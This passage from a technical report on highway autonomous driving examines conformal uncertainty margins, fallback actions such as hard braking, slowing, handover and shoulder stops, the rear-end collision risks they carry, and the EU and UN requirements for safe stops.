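Another comparison is better evidence for the margin itself. Huang and colleagues varied the switching threshold at speeds of up to 40 m/s and compared the conformal margin with five alternatives, including an ensemble of five networks and the prediction without any margin. For the same length of run, the car drove faster with the conformal margin than with any of the alternatives. The conformal method also needs only one prediction network and one addition per step.

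None of the learned policies used the margin as well as the simple switch. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policies never learned what to do when the margin was large because it was nearly always small in training. Lin and colleagues' merging policy may have failed for the same reason, since it trained among cars whose speeds hardly varied. A developer could try to fix this by adding unfamiliar traffic to the training, but it would then no longer be unfamiliar.

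### When caution makes errors smaller

Switching to the cautious policy helps only if it leads to situations in which the predictions improve. Huang and colleagues call a policy "eventually safe" if, whenever the margin stays above some level for a certain number of steps, the miss rate over those steps is below the allowed rate. The idea is that a robot can make the scene easier to predict by slowing down. They tried this on a real four-legged robot, which slowed down when a network predicted that its camera would lose track of its position. The robot followed its path more accurately, but the network raised so many false alarms that the researchers added a rule to detect them.

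As written, the condition is about prediction errors, not crashes. If errors can't exceed $B$, every policy meets the condition when the margin is $B$, even one that drives into the car ahead. A useful condition for highways would require the cautious action to lower the risk of collision within the time available. Slowing down may do that in open traffic, but not when a stationary car is 60 m ahead.

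The car can also switch back and forth between the two policies. While the cautious policy drives, the predictions are good and the margin shrinks, so the fast policy takes over again even if the traffic is as unfamiliar as before. In the example above, a margin that grew by 0.45 in five misses shrinks back after 45 correct predictions, which take 4.5 seconds at ten checks per second. *Causal Scene Narration* limits this switching by keeping its backup driver in control for a minimum number of steps.

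### Hard braking with a car close behind

Hard braking prevented a crash in the truck experiment's test with a stationary car, but it can cause a crash if another vehicle follows closely. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s when the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. Each vehicle needs 78 m to stop once it brakes, but the follower first covers 25 m at full speed, so the gap shrinks by 25 m.

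The steady gaps calculated earlier for simulated drivers were 37.5 m for a time gap of 1 s and 20.2 m for 0.5 s. The larger gap leaves 12.5 m to spare. With the smaller gap, the follower hits the ego vehicle about 5.5 seconds after the braking starts, when the ego vehicle is moving at 2.8 m/s and the follower at 6.8 m/s. If the follower can brake at only 3 m/s², the gap has to be at least 51 m, so neither gap is large enough.

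The speed difference at impact in the first case is 4 m/s, which is much less dangerous than hitting a stationary car at highway speed. Hard braking can therefore still be the better choice when there is a real obstacle ahead, but after a false alarm the collision prevents nothing worse. With 38 false alarms for every correct one, as in the earlier calculation, braking hard at every alarm makes sense only if a missed danger is at least 38 times as harmful as an unnecessary emergency stop.

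Gentle braking is much easier for the follower. If the ego vehicle brakes at 1.6 m/s², which would also have been enough for the truck, a follower who brakes at 4 m/s² after one second loses only about 1.3 m of the gap. Slowing from 25 to 20 m/s and staying there shortens the gap by at most 5 m if the follower copies the braking one second later, and it reduces the ego vehicle's stopping distance from 78 to 50 m. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for easing off and a much higher one for hard braking.

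Huang and colleagues' policies receive no information about vehicles behind them, so they can't account for a close follower when deciding whether to brake.

### Other fallback actions

Many fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes. A high-performance controller drives, and if it risks breaking a safety condition, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. The table compares what the simpler controller or a person might do next. Its entries are based on what each action requires, because no single highway experiment has tried them all.

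| Response | Advantage | Danger on a highway | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Shortest stopping distance | A close follower may hit the car | Enough space behind |
| Slower driving | Little harm after a false alarm | Not enough if the lane is blocked | An early warning |
| Rule-based planner | Engineers can check its behaviour in advance | The situation may be outside its rules | Correct positions of nearby objects |
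| Handing over to a person | Human judgement of a strange scene | The person may respond too late | An attentive driver and several seconds |
| Stopping on the shoulder | Gets the car out of the traffic | Lane changes through the unfamiliar traffic | A free shoulder and working sensors |

A fallback that suits city streets may not suit a highway. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the rule-based backup driver makes no lane changes, drives 40% slower and keeps a gap of 5 m. It would slow a car from 25 m/s to 15 m/s, and at that speed a 5 m gap is only a third of a second. The tests never triggered the backup driver, so they don't show how well it drives. All the measured effect came from limits on steering and throttle while the learned system was driving.

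*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions methods that check before a manoeuvre whether a fallback would still be feasible. On a highway, such a check could rule out a lane change that leaves too little space to brake afterwards. The final fallback may not be checked. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car brakes if none of its candidate paths passes the safety check, even if braking would fail that check too.

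Handing control to a driver takes time. If the driver needs eight seconds to look up and understand the scene, a car at 25 m/s covers 200 m in that time, which is the truck policy's whole observation range. UN Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by MarkLines, therefore requires an automated lane-keeping system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond.

Stopping on the shoulder takes even longer. From the far lane of a four-lane carriageway, three lane changes of four seconds each cover 300 m at 25 m/s, even without waiting for gaps. Stopping in the lane is quicker, but it makes the ego vehicle a stationary car, which another vehicle's policy may never have encountered. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when other drivers don't behave as expected. It adds that the logic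 for handing control between systems introduces its own failures, which research tends to neglect.

### Official requirements for a safe stop

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires credible simulation, and it also requires a fully automated vehicle to recognize when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. The vehicle must then stop in the safest possible place, taking account of the surrounding traffic. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. In the example above, braking at 4 m/s² would still cause a collision with a follower 20.2 m behind.

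The conditions the vehicle has to recognize include rain, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. The list does not include drivers who keep shorter gaps than the simulated drivers did in training. A design domain can, by definition, include traffic characteristics, but the manufacturer sets the boundaries, so a shift in driving habits may not count as leaving the domain.

After such a stop, the vehicle may leave only when its self-checks or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. A false alarm that triggers this procedure therefore leaves the vehicle stopped on or beside the road, which is another reason to start with a milder response. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but did not change these stopping requirements.

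The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Under the older of two vehicle agreements, the regulation fails if more than a fifth of member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The United States belongs only to the newer agreement, under which each country puts the rules through its own national process, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

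The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how, according to proposed guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle could stop in the lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space. A related proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, notes that manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Regulators could therefore have no record of a fallback that stopped the car but endangered others.

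*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that manufacturers provide more detailed evidence. They would report how long the car takes to detect a problem, start the fallback and reach a safe state, where it stops, and how often it succeeds, with a confidence interval. They would also report the test conditions, such as the type of fault and the surrounding traffic. For example, a car that needs two seconds to detect unfamiliar traffic and half a second to start braking travels 62.5 m at 25 m/s before it slows. If braking takes another 78 m, the car needs about 141 m of clear road ahead. The test would also have to record how closely another vehicle was following.
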